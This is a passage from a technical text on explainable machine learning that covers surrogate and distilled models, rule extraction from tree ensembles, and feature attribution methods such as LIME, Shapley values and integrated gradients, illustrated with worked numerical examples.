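with similar terms for pairs of features. This measure can be large even when the predictions barely move. Moving 0.5 from height's coefficient to weight's in the age model, as in the earlier example of correlated features, gives an MSS of 0.5, but the mean squared change in the predictions is only 0.05. Someone reading the coefficients would notice a large revision that someone reading only the predictions would miss.

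For explainable boosting machines, starting from the old model's predictions at least halved the square root of the MSS in eight of the nine combinations and raised it by less than 5% in the other. Predictive error changed by less than 1% in most combinations. Keeping the old model's training settings also helped in most cases, again with little increase in predictive error. Without such steps, the choice of pair terms was one source of instability. In the model of claim frequency on Belgian data, most of the pairs that contributed heavily to the change appeared in only one of the two versions.

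Côté and Côté simulated each update without using dates, so the new customers resembled the old ones. If driving habits or repair costs had changed, starting from the old model could have preserved outdated relationships, and the loss of accuracy might have been larger.

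## Simplifying a complex model after it is trained

The methods described so far build a simple model directly from the data. A developer can also train the full model first and derive a simple one from it. The simple model can then replace the full model or be used to explain it while the full model stays in use.

### Fitting a surrogate

The most direct way to derive a simple model is *distillation*, which trains it on the full model's outputs instead of the true outcomes:

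1. Train the full model.
2. Choose a set of inputs and record the full model's output for each.
3. Fit a small model, such as a short tree, to these outputs.
4. On new cases, compare the small model's predictions with the full model's outputs, which gives its fidelity, and with the true outcomes, which gives its predictive accuracy.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines fidelity as the simplified model's accuracy when the full model's outputs are taken as the right answers.

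Suppose a developer fits a surrogate that uses only height to the full age model's estimates for the children in the data. Its coefficient for height is $2.12 - 0.94 \times 0.9 = 1.27$. The surrogate accounts for 91% of the variance in the full model's estimates but only 80% of the variance in age, so reporting only the first figure would make the surrogate look more accurate than it is.

The inputs in step 2 do not have to be real, because the full model can label as many invented cases as the developer wants. But the choice of inputs affects the surrogate. If the developer invents children whose heights and weights are unrelated, the best coefficient for height is 2.12.

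| Inputs that the full model labels | Height coefficient | MSE against the full model, real children | MSE against true ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real children | 1.27 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Invented children, height and weight unrelated | 2.12 | 0.88 | 1.13 |

Both coefficients correctly describe the full model. Among real children, who are usually heavier if they are taller, the model's estimate rises by 1.27 for each standard deviation of height. If weight stays fixed, it rises by 2.12. A reader who doesn't know which inputs the developer used could easily mistake one number for the other.

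Fitting the surrogate in the first row directly to the true ages by least squares gives exactly the same model, so distillation gained nothing. This always happens when both models are linear, both fits use least squares on the same cases, and the surrogate's features are a subset of the full model's. Distillation can help more when the outcomes are noisy or scarce, or when the small model is a tree that grows greedily. A full model's output of 0.51 or 0.99 indicates how close a case was, which a yes-or-no outcome does not.

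### Replacing the full model or explaining it

A developer who deploys the small model in place of the full one needs it to be accurate. Its fidelity to the full model doesn't matter, because the small model now makes the predictions and serves as its own explanation. The right comparison is with a model of the same size trained directly on the data. If the distilled model is no more accurate than that one, training the full model was unnecessary.

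If the full model stays in use, the surrogate has to reproduce its predictions, including its mistakes. Suppose the full model rejects a loan applicant who would have repaid. A small model that accepts the applicant is correct, which makes it better for deployment, but it is a worse explanation because it doesn't reproduce the full model's rejection.

A surrogate's fidelity only narrows the range of its possible accuracy. If a full model gets 90% of yes-or-no cases right and a surrogate agrees with it on 90%, the surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 100% if the surrogate disagrees only on the cases the full model gets wrong, and 80% if it disagrees only on cases the full model gets right.

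### Extracting rules from a tree ensemble

A small model can also reuse parts of the full one. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, a 2025 preprint by Brian Liu, Rahul Mazumder and Peter Radchenko, treats each node in a collection of trees as a candidate rule. The rule's conditions are those on the path from the root to the node, so a node two levels down gives a rule with two conditions, even if the tree has six levels. Earlier extraction methods such as RuleFit kept every rule at its full depth.

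The method chooses rules by solving

$$\min_{z,\,w} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert y - \sum_i w_i M_i \Big\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_i w_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_i z_i \le K.$$

The index $i$ runs over all nodes of all trees. The binary variable $z_i$ is 1 if the model keeps rule $i$ and 0 otherwise, and a dropped rule must have a weight $w_i$ of zero. For each case that reaches node $i$, $M_i$ contains the node's average outcome minus the overall mean, and for every other case it contains zero. Another constraint prevents the model from keeping both a node and one of its descendants. The second term is a ridge penalty. $K$ limits the number of rules if every $a_i$ is 1, and the total number of conditions if each $a_i$ is the depth of node $i$.

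Here $y$ contains the true outcomes, not the ensemble's predictions. The ensemble supplies candidate rules, and fitting them to the data determines which are kept and how much weight each gets. The result is a new model to deploy. The optimization problem includes no measure of how closely this model matches the ensemble, so anyone using the rules to explain the ensemble would have to measure that separately.

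Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko give an exact algorithm and an approximate one that improves one tree's rules at a time. With about 1,500 nodes and 1,000 cases, the exact algorithm found the best 20 rules in under two seconds, while the solver Gurobi had not solved the same problem after three hours. With 10,000 nodes and 10,000 cases, the exact algorithm took almost an hour and the approximate one took about eight seconds.

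### The statistical guarantee

The paper proves a bound for the exact solution. Let $f^*$ be the true relationship between features and outcome, $\hat{f}$ the extracted model, and $\mathcal{C}(K)$ the set of all models that the ensemble's rules can form within the limit of $K$ rules. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\lVert \hat{f} - f^* \rVert_n^2 \;\lesssim\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal{C}(K)} \Big\{ \lVert f - f^* \rVert_n^2 + \frac{\lVert w(f) \rVert^2}{n\gamma} \Big\} + \sigma^2\, \frac{K D \log(enp)}{n} + \sigma^2\, \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

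The left side is the extracted model's average squared error on the $n$ training inputs, measured against the true values without noise. The term in braces is the error of the best possible selection of rules, plus the ridge penalty on its weights. The remaining terms are the extra error from choosing rules using noisy data, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $D$ the maximum depth of the trees and $p$ the number of features. The symbol $\lesssim$ means that the bound holds up to a constant factor, which the theorem doesn't specify. As the data grow, the extracted model therefore does about as well as someone who knew the truth but had to use the same rules, though both do badly if the ensemble contains no good short rules.

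The bound can be loose in practice. With ten rules from six-level trees, 4,000 cases and 15,000 features, the third term is about $0.28\,\sigma^2$, ignoring the unknown constant. Ten times as many cases would reduce it to about $0.03\,\sigma^2$. The theorem also covers a solution that a solver has certified as nearly optimal, but not the approximate algorithm used in the paper's main benchmark.

### How much accuracy extraction recovers

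The household income example from the discussion of trees used a survey with about 4,000 respondents and 15,000 features. Ten extracted rules closed most of the accuracy gap between the single tree and the boosted ensemble. A second example predicts how many days a patient will spend in intensive care, using data from 21,023 admissions. The table gives the out-of-sample $R^2$, the share of variance explained in new data.

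| Target | Single tree | Boosted ensemble | Ten extracted rules | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 81% |
| Days in intensive care | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 91% |

The income tree had only four leaves, so some of its disadvantage may come from having fewer rules.

The intensive care model is a scorecard whose items add or subtract days. For example, it subtracts 1.82 days if the patient's lungs need only moderate ventilator pressure. Its ten rules overlap, which makes them harder to read than ten separate statements. Four of them involve the number of distinct diagnoses. For a patient on a ventilator with frequent measurements of breath volume and no pressure support, these four rules together add nothing for eight diagnoses, 2.93 days for nine, 5.98 for 17 and 7.84 for 22. A reader has to combine the four rules to see this pattern,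 which an additive model would show as a single curve.

Across 25 data sets, sets of ten rules typically lost about 10% of the ensemble's $R^2$, and sets of 25 rules lost about 5%. The extracted rules also predicted better on average than single trees of the same size trained to imitate the ensemble. Their advantage over FIRE, the best earlier extraction method, was about 50% for ensembles of seven-level trees but 8% for ensembles of three-level trees. The 8% figure is the fairer comparison because FIRE cannot shorten rules, so a developer using it would probably start from shallow trees.

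A small model is not necessarily readable. In a separate test, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko shrank ensembles by a factor of about 300 with a median loss of 2.3% of $R^2$, but the smaller models still had hundreds of rules. Vu and Watson (2026), in *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles*, also aim for small models, mainly so that they fit on devices with little memory. Their method finds the main patterns in an ensemble's predictions and trains a compact model to reproduce them. For developers who want readable rules, *WoodTapper* (Sakho et al., 2026) provides a Python package that extracts them from standard kinds of tree ensemble.

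### Going through intermediate models

A full model may be too complicated for a very simple one to imitate well. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, judged a method by how much it helps a simple model of a fixed kind. If a short tree's error falls from 20% to 15% with the full model's help, the ratio of the new error to the old is 0.75, and lower ratios are better. In experiments with images of handwritten digits, they found that the most complex full model did not always help the simple model most.

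*Multihop* (Dhurandhar and Pedapati, 2021) passes information from a complex model to a simple one through a chain of increasingly simple models. The algorithm tries a random selection of intermediate models, such as smaller ensembles, and keeps the one that most improves the final simple model. It then looks for a still simpler model to add to the chain. The experiments limited the chain to three steps.

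They illustrate the idea by approximating a fifth-degree polynomial with a straight line. Fitting the line directly to noisy outputs of the polynomial gave a mean squared error of 2.29. Fitting a cubic to those outputs and then the line to the cubic cut the error by more than half. The loss used to fit the line gave little weight to distant points, but the mean squared error gave them full weight. The cubic probably helped by smoothing the steep ends of the curve, so that points there were no longer outliers under the line's loss. When the line was fitted by least squares, the cubic made no difference. As in the age example, this is because every straight line is also a cubic, so fitting a cubic and then a line by least squares gives the same line as fitting the line directly.

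On real data, the simple model was usually a tree with at most three levels. The table gives the simple model's test accuracy, in percent, after distillation from two kinds of full model.

| Data set | Trained directly | From boosted trees | From boosted trees, with a chain | From a neural network | From a neural network, with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 68.6 | 68.8 | 71.2 | 64.8 | 66.4 |
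| Magic | 76.8 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 72.1 | 75.5 |
| Higgs | 59.6 | 57.6 | 65.8 | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| Waveform | 70.3 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Diabetes | 75.0 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 71.6 | 74.0 |

The chain improved on one-step distillation in every pair. But on all five data sets, a tree distilled straight from a neural network was worse than one trained directly, and on three of them the chain did not make up the loss. This contradicts the paper's claim that chains consistently beat ordinary training. Some of the gain may also come from choosing among many candidate trees, an advantage the directly trained tree did not have. When the researchers stopped varying the intermediate models at random, chains from boosted trees beat one-step distillation by more than 0.2 points on only one of the five data sets.

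Dhurandhar and Pedapati acknowledge that the smoothing sacrifices some fidelity. Chains are therefore a poor choice for explaining the original model, though they suit a developer who wants to deploy the small one. More recent work has mostly tried to improve the single step from the complex model to the small one. The distillation methods that Vu and Watson review go straight from the ensemble to the small model. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Lu and Lee, 2025) proposes another way to distil a complex model into a tree.

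### Rudin's objection to surrogates

The argument by Rudin that an explanation cannot have perfect fidelity, which came up at the start, is a case against relying on surrogates for important decisions. It has five steps:

1. An explanation of a complex model is a second model that is supposed to reproduce its outputs.
2. A perfect copy would make the original unnecessary.
3. So if people still need the original, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
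4. Nobody can know for certain whether the explanation of a particular case is one of the wrong ones.
5. So nobody can trust the explanations, or the model that they explain.

The first step describes surrogates well, though not every post hoc explanation. The second is right if the perfect copy is also readable, but the copy may not be. Vu and Watson describe a method that finds the smallest single tree with exactly the same predictions as an ensemble. Finding this tree is NP-hard, and it can be enormous. A tree that large can replace the ensemble for prediction, but it doesn't make the ensemble's behaviour any easier to understand.

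Suppose a lender's full model rejects 200 of 1,000 applicants, and a surrogate gives the same decision as the full model for 900 of the 1,000.

| | Surrogate rejects | Surrogate accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Full model rejects** | 140 | 60 |
| **Full model accepts** | 40 | 760 |

The surrogate's 90% agreement with the model is only 10 percentage points higher than the 80% that a surrogate would reach by accepting everyone. The 200 people who were turned down most need an explanation, but for 60 of them (30%), the surrogate's explanation is for an acceptance. A developer should therefore report fidelity separately for the cases that need explaining.

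The fourth step is too strong. The lender can run both models on every applicant, so it knows which 60 explanations fail. The 140 rejections on which the models agree are a bigger problem. The full model might reject someone for having large debts while the surrogate rejects the same person for having changed jobs recently, and comparing outputs cannot reveal this. Rudin raises the same objection about COMPAS and race, and it would apply even if the two models agreed on every applicant. A local surrogate, which imitates the model only around one case, can reduce the number of disagreements, but it can still reach the same decision as the model for different reasons.

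The second half of the last step goes too far, because a bad explanation is not evidence that the model predicts badly. The lender can measure the model's accuracy on test data without any explanation. But a rejected applicant can't learn from that accuracy why the lender refused the loan, so the lender still should not use these surrogates to give reasons for individual decisions.

### When an approximate account is enough

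Some philosophers reply that scientific explanations are often deliberately inexact. Physicists, for instance, treat gas molecules as points without size, and the resulting law predicts pressure well. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that the natural sciences commonly use idealisations, or intentional distortions, and have not held explanations to a standard of strict truth. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* applies the same idea to the charge that surrogates merely rationalise a model's outputs because they work differently inside. If a surrogate is an idealised model of the original, this difference is no longer a decisive objection.

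Physicists know that the law fails at high pressures, and a developer who relies on the comparison should likewise find out where a surrogate fails. This matters even in an audit of overall behaviour, where the reply is most persuasive. Suppose half the 1,000 applicants live in a northern district and half in a southern one, and the full model rejects 100 in each. If the 60 rejections that the surrogate misses are all in the north and its 40 extra rejections are all in the south, the surrogate rejects 8% of northerners and 28% of southerners. An auditor who relied on it would report a large disparity that the full model does not have.

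The auditor can avoid this mistake by counting the full model's own decisions. The surrogate is more useful for deciding what to count. If a surrogate tree splits on part-time work, the auditor can check how the full model treats part-time and full-time workers with similar records. If the split is misleading, the auditor has wasted only one check. Rudin accepts that many explanation methods produce useful summaries of a model's predictions, but suggests calling these summaries "trends" or "summary statistics" instead of explanations.

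A surrogate is much weaker evidence that a problem is absent. If the full model wrongly rejects ten of the 1,000 applicants because of a rare combination of features, a surrogate can miss all ten and still agree with the full model 99% of the time. A small model has room for only a few rules, so it will usually leave out rare patterns like this one. An auditor has to look for them in the full model.

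## Attributing predictions to features without changing the model

A surrogate for a whole model has to approximate every prediction with the same few terms. An attribution method instead explains one prediction at a time by scoring how far each feature moved that prediction from a reference point.

For a child one standard deviation above average in both height and weight, the full age model predicts an age 2.12 − 0.94 = 1.18 above average. Several attribution methods assign 2.12 to height and −0.94 to weight, while others assign 0.74 to height and 0.44 to weight. Both pairs add up to 1.18. They differ because every attribution method needs a definition of what it means to leave a feature out, and these methods use different ones.

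### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a small linear surrogate that only has to imitate the full model near one input:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make several thousand variants by switching off random parts. Switching off a word deletes it, and switching off a patch turns it grey.
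3. Run the full model on every variant.
4. Give each variant $z$ the weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original input $x$ and $\sigma$ is a width that the user sets.
5. Choose $K$ parts with the lasso, then fit their coefficients by weighted least squares. These coefficients are the scores.

The surrogate is $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $z'$ lists the parts of a variant as ones and zeros. LIME looks for the $w$ that solves

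$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert_0 \le K.$$

Best subset selection limits the number of features in a model. Post hoc attribution can apply the same limit to the explanation instead, so a text classifier can use 20,000 words while the explanation shows the reader six. The limit makes the explanation less faithful to the model but doesn't change the model itself.

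The age model is small enough to show how much $K$ and the width $\sigma$ affect LIME's scores. If absent features are set to their averages, the four variants of the tall, heavy child have estimates of 0, 2.12, −0.94 and 1.18. With $K = 2$, LIME returns 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight at any width, since the model is linear. With $K = 1$, it keeps only height, whose score absorbs part of weight's negative effect. The amount depends on $\sigma$. If LIME samples each variant once and switching off one feature counts as a distance of 1, the score is 1.43 at $\sigma = 1$. It approaches 1.18 for very narrow widths and 1.65 for very wide ones.

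Ribeiro and colleagues note that the user can measure how well the surrogate fits the variants and report this with the explanation. A poor fit may mean that the model curves sharply even close to the input, or that the chosen parts cannot represent what the prediction depends on. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches cannot show that the colour is responsible.

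LIME's computing time depends on how fast the full model runs, because LIME calls it once per variant. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 variants, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

### Shapley values

SHAP takes its formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn something together could share it fairly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the earnings. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction to expect when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $d$ features, the score for feature $i$ is

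$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

If the features are revealed one at a time, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the expected prediction when $i$ is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The earlier commuter train example shows how this method handles an interaction. The two-level tree gives a morning train into the city a 90% chance of being crowded. Someone who knows neither the time nor the direction should expect 50%, and learning only one of them doesn't change that. Whichever feature is learned second therefore gets all 40 percentage points, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 20. An evening train into the city has a 10% chance of being crowded, so the same direction gets −20.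 Both sets of scores are correct, but neither is enough on its own to recover the rule.

Shapley proved that only this formula has four properties:

- The scores add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Two features that always contribute the same amount get the same score.
- A feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- If one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

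Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions, which includes *consistency*. If a feature contributes at least as much to one model as to another, whichever other features are present, its score for the first model must not be lower. They conclude that any other additive method of this kind, including LIME with its usual weights, either violates consistency or produces scores that do not add up to the prediction. The one-feature LIME explanation does not add up, since it gives a score of 1.43 for a prediction of 1.18.

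The uniqueness proof takes $v$ as given, so it doesn't establish how to compute $v$. The two answers for the child come from computing $v$ in different ways.

### What stands in for an absent feature

Most models cannot run with a value missing, so something has to fill the gap. *Independent replacement* draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big],$$

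where $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{\bar{S}}$ the random ones. *Conditioning* draws them only from cases that match the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditioning but often estimate them by assuming that the features are independent, so the term "SHAP values" can refer to the results of either method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a third option, which uses a single fixed reference value for each feature. For a linear model, using each feature's average as its reference value gives the same scores as assuming independence.

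In a linear model, independent replacement gives each feature its coefficient times its distance from the average, which for the child is 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight. Conditioning also depends on how the features are related. If height and weight follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, children with a height of 1 have an average weight of 0.9, so the expected estimate is $2.12 - 0.94 \times 0.9 = 1.27$ given only the height. Given only the weight, it is $2.12 \times 0.9 - 0.94 = 0.97$.

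| | Independent replacement | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected estimate, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Height known | 2.12 | 1.27 |
| Weight known | −0.94 | 0.97 |
| Both known | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| **Score for height** | 2.12 | 0.74 |
| **Score for weight** | −0.94 | 0.44 |

For this child, conditioning moves $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(2.12 + 0.94)$ from height's score to weight's, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. When $\rho$ is 0.9, this amount is 1.38, which is enough to turn weight's score from negative to positive. With the same coefficients, any correlation above 0.61 would do the same. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 0.59, half the prediction, because each measurement then determines the other.

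A score of −0.94 describes what the model does with the number in the weight column. A score of 0.44 describes how much learning the child's weight changes the model's expected output, including through what weight reveals about height. The second kind of score can surprise people, because it can be nonzero even when a child's weight is exactly average. If such a child has a height of 1, the model's estimate is 2.12, and conditioning attributes 0.42 of that to weight. Average weight is informative here because it is low for a child that tall.

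Conditioning can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the developer deploys the height-only model, $1.27 \cdot \text{height}$. For the tall, heavy child, conditioning gives height 0.70 and weight 0.57, even though the model doesn't use weight. The third of Shapley's properties still holds, because weight changes $v$ when height is unknown. But an auditor who found a large conditional score for race in a lending model could not conclude that the model uses race. The linear surrogate for COMPAS had the same weakness.

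Independent replacement avoids this, but it runs the model on unlikely cases. To find what height contributes alone, it combines a height of 1 with weights from the whole population, though only about 2% of children that tall are of average weight or lighter. The training data contains few such cases. A linear model extends smoothly to them, but the outputs of a neural network or a set of boosted trees can be almost arbitrary there, and they still count towards the score.

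Independent replacement is better for determining whether the model uses a feature, because a feature absent from the formula always gets a score of zero. Conditioning suits questions about what information the predictions carry. Anyone who publishes the scores should state which method they used, because readers can't tell from the numbers.

With independent replacement, attribution often adds nothing to what an inherently interpretable model already shows. In *Shapley Explanation Networks*, Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021) note that the Shapley values of an additive model without pair terms are the values of its functions, if each function is measured from its value at the reference. They then build networks from small modules, each with only a few inputs, so that each network computes exact Shapley values along with its prediction. This restricts the model during training, so it belongs with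 the methods in the earlier sections.

### Shapley values and sequences of models

The numbers 1.27 and 0.97 are also the coefficients of the best models that use only height and only weight, respectively. They are those models' estimates for a child with a value of 1 on both features. In this example, conditioning on some of the features gives the same result as refitting the model with only those features. The conditional Shapley values are therefore averages over two short sequences of models.

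| Order of adding features and refitting | Estimates | Change from height | Change from weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height first | 0, 1.27, 1.18 | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| Weight first | 0, 0.97, 1.18 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Average | | 0.74 | 0.44 |

This happens for the same reason that the height-only surrogate in the previous section was identical to a height-only model fitted to the true ages. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature, so a smaller linear model gets the same coefficients whether it is fitted to the true ages or to the full model's estimates. With Gaussian features, a linear model fitted to those estimates gives exactly their average among children with the known measurements, which is $v(S)$.

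This equality requires the full model and all the smaller ones to be least squares fits without a penalty, on the same population that supplies the conditional averages. The average of each feature given the known ones must also be a linear function of them, as it is for Gaussian features. The equality extends to nonlinear models if every model outputs the true average of the target given its features. It fails under shrinkage. It also fails when the full model is bad, because conditioning reproduces the model's mistakes, whereas refitting corrects them. For example, if the model to explain is $-0.94 \cdot \text{weight}$, conditioning on a weight of 1 gives −0.94, but refitting gives 0.97.

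Lundberg and Lee describe an older method, Shapley regression values, that refits the model on every subset of features. With the 18 features of the bike-sharing data, that would mean fitting 262,144 models.

An interpretable path, the sequence of models growing by small steps described earlier, shows the reader one order of adding features. The matching kind of step is the alternative one, which adds a feature and lets the other coefficients change. With equal weights on the steps, the path that starts with height has a loss of 0.42 + 0.25 = 0.67, and the path that starts with weight has a loss of 1.35. A developer would show the first path, and the reader would learn that height takes this child's estimate to 1.27 and weight then lowers it by 0.09. The Shapley value for weight, 0.44, averages that small correction with a large contribution from the order the developer would have rejected.

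Bertsimas and colleagues define the usual step as changing a single coefficient. This corresponds to independent replacement, because setting a coefficient to zero has the same effect on an estimate as setting its feature to the average. One direct path therefore passes through an estimate of 2.12 and the other through −0.94 before both reach 1.18. The order of the steps affects the path's loss but not the credit each feature gets.

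Choosing one order is clearer when one order is plainly better. It is less attractive for height and arm span, whose covariances with age were 1.27 and 1.26. For a child with a value of 1 on both features, a path that starts with height attributes 1.27 to height and 0.06 to arm span. A few more children in the data could reverse the order and give nearly all the credit to arm span. Averaging over the orders gives 0.67 and 0.66, and these values would hardly change. However, the average does not show that either feature alone would have been enough, which a path makes obvious at its second step. A path also explains the model for every child at once, so a reader can work out any child's estimate after each step, whereas Shapley values have to be computed again for each child.

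### Computing Shapley values

The exact formula requires computing $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of features. With 20 features, there are about a million sets, and if each expectation is an average over 100 cases from the data, one explanation takes more than 100 million predictions. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at 15 or 20 features.

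Beyond that, most users sample. One option is to draw random orders and average the changes, where halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. *Kernel SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee found needs fewer model calls for similar accuracy, works like LIME with different weights. It fits a linear surrogate to masked inputs and gives a mask with $m$ of the $d$ features present the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{m}\, m\,(d-m)}.$$

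With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a mask with one or nine features present 70 times the weight of a mask with five. LIME gives its largest weights only to masks with nearly all features present. If Kernel SHAP uses every mask, its weights produce the exact Shapley values, provided that the fit matches the model's prediction when all features are present and the average prediction when none are. In practice, it uses a sample of masks and usually replaces absent features independently of the present ones.

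*TreeSHAP* uses the structure of a tree ensemble to compute exact Shapley values quickly. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time grows with $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$. For the boosted ensemble for household income, with 500 trees of up to 64 leaves and six levels, $TLD^2$ is about 1.2 million. The formula does not include the number of features, which was 15,000 in the survey. The user still has to choose how to treat a feature as absent. One version averages over a reference data set, and another estimates conditional averages from the number of training cases that went down each branch. The two versions give different values when features are correlated.

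### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow an approach that needs less computation, because a single backward pass gives the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. But the gradient at the input alone is not enough for attribution. Suppose a network's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its only feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature would get no credit even though it produced the entire output.

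*Integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, propose, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a *baseline* $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half, and multiplying the average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. The computation goes as follows:

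1. Choose the baseline.
2. Take evenly spaced points on the line and compute the gradient at each.
3. Average the gradients, and multiply each feature's average by its distance from the baseline.
4. Check that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. If they don't, use more points.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough for integrated gradients to approximate its integral to within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, following just one ordering of the features in the Shapley formula would take 10,000 model calls. Integrated gradients cannot explain decision trees because it needs useful gradients, and a tree's output is flat almost everywhere.

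The age model has the same gradient everywhere, so integrated gradients with the average child as baseline again gives 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight. The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a child one standard deviation below average on both features, height gets 4.24 and weight gets −1.88. If it is a child of the same height and average weight, height gets 0.

Letzgus and colleagues argue that the reference matters especially when the output is a quantity with a unit, such as an age or a price. A classifier has a natural neutral point at the boundary between two classes, whereas a user of an age model may want to know why an estimate is 1.18 and not 1. The answer depends on which child with an estimate of 1 is used as the baseline. If that child has a height of 0.92 and a weight of 1, height gets the whole difference of 0.18. If the child instead has a height of 1 and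 a weight of 1.19, weight gets the whole difference, also as a positive contribution.

For images, the usual baseline is black. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gets a score near zero from the network, and they note that random noise would also qualify. With a black baseline, the formula gives every black pixel an attribution of zero because the pixel equals its baseline value, even if the network recognised a black cat by its colour.

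The straight line is also a choice. (It runs through different inputs to a fixed model, whereas an interpretable path runs through different models.) *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved routes keep the other basic properties of integrated gradients but may treat interchangeable features unequally. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always treats such features alike. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out that averages over several routes can also do this, and Shapley values with a fixed reference are one such average. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the line, while Shapley values give each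 number half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

### What the user has to choose

| Method | Needs from the model | Computation for one prediction | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs | One call per variant, often thousands | Parts, their replacements, distance and width, number of variants, $K$ |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | $2^d$ sets of features, times the cases averaged for each | What replaces absent features, reference data |
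| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | The sampled masks, times the cases averaged for each | As above, and the number of masks |
| TreeSHAP | The trees themselves | Grows with $TLD^2$ | Averaging over reference data or down the branches |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | Baseline, route, number of points |

Some of these settings only trade time for precision. More masks bring Kernel SHAP closer to a definite answer, and more points do the same for integrated gradients. The baseline, the replacement rule and LIME's width change the answer itself, and more computation can't show which choice is right. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and want these reported with every published score.

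Only LIME has a built-in limit on the length of an explanation. The other methods score every feature. A developer who shows an applicant only the five largest Shapley values out of 300 has made the explanation sparse, and should also show the sum of the other 295.

### The case for attribution

The strongest practical argument for attribution is that it works on models already in use. A hospital or lender may have bought a model it cannot retrain, but LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs. The developer also doesn't have to lose any accuracy. Letzgus and colleagues describe this as separating two jobs, so that the developer can pick the best model for the task and think about explanations afterwards. Bersimas and colleagues say many practitioners prefer to work this way because they want to keep the accuracy of complex models. Since LIME runs on any classifier, a team can also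 compare explanations from a forest and a neural network in the same format.

Researchers have also used attribution to find real faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test data came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so accuracy on it could not have revealed this fault.

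Sundararajan and colleagues found a different kind of fault in a network that predicts how molecules behave. Integrated gradients gave several atoms in one molecule identical scores although their neighbours were different. The researchers traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not tell some atoms apart. In both cases, researchers used the scores to decide where to look, then confirmed the fault by examining the training data or the network's design.

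## Checking whether an attribution is true to the model

Nobody can look up the right attribution for a complex model, so mistakes are hard to spot. The strongest check gets round this by running the attribution method on a different model whose true contributions are easy to read. An additive model without pair terms works well:

1. Fit it to the same data as the full model.
2. For a few hundred cases, read each feature's contribution off its shape function and subtract the function's average.
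3. Run the attribution method on the same cases, with the settings intended for the full model.
4. Compare the scores with the contributions, feature by feature, including their signs.

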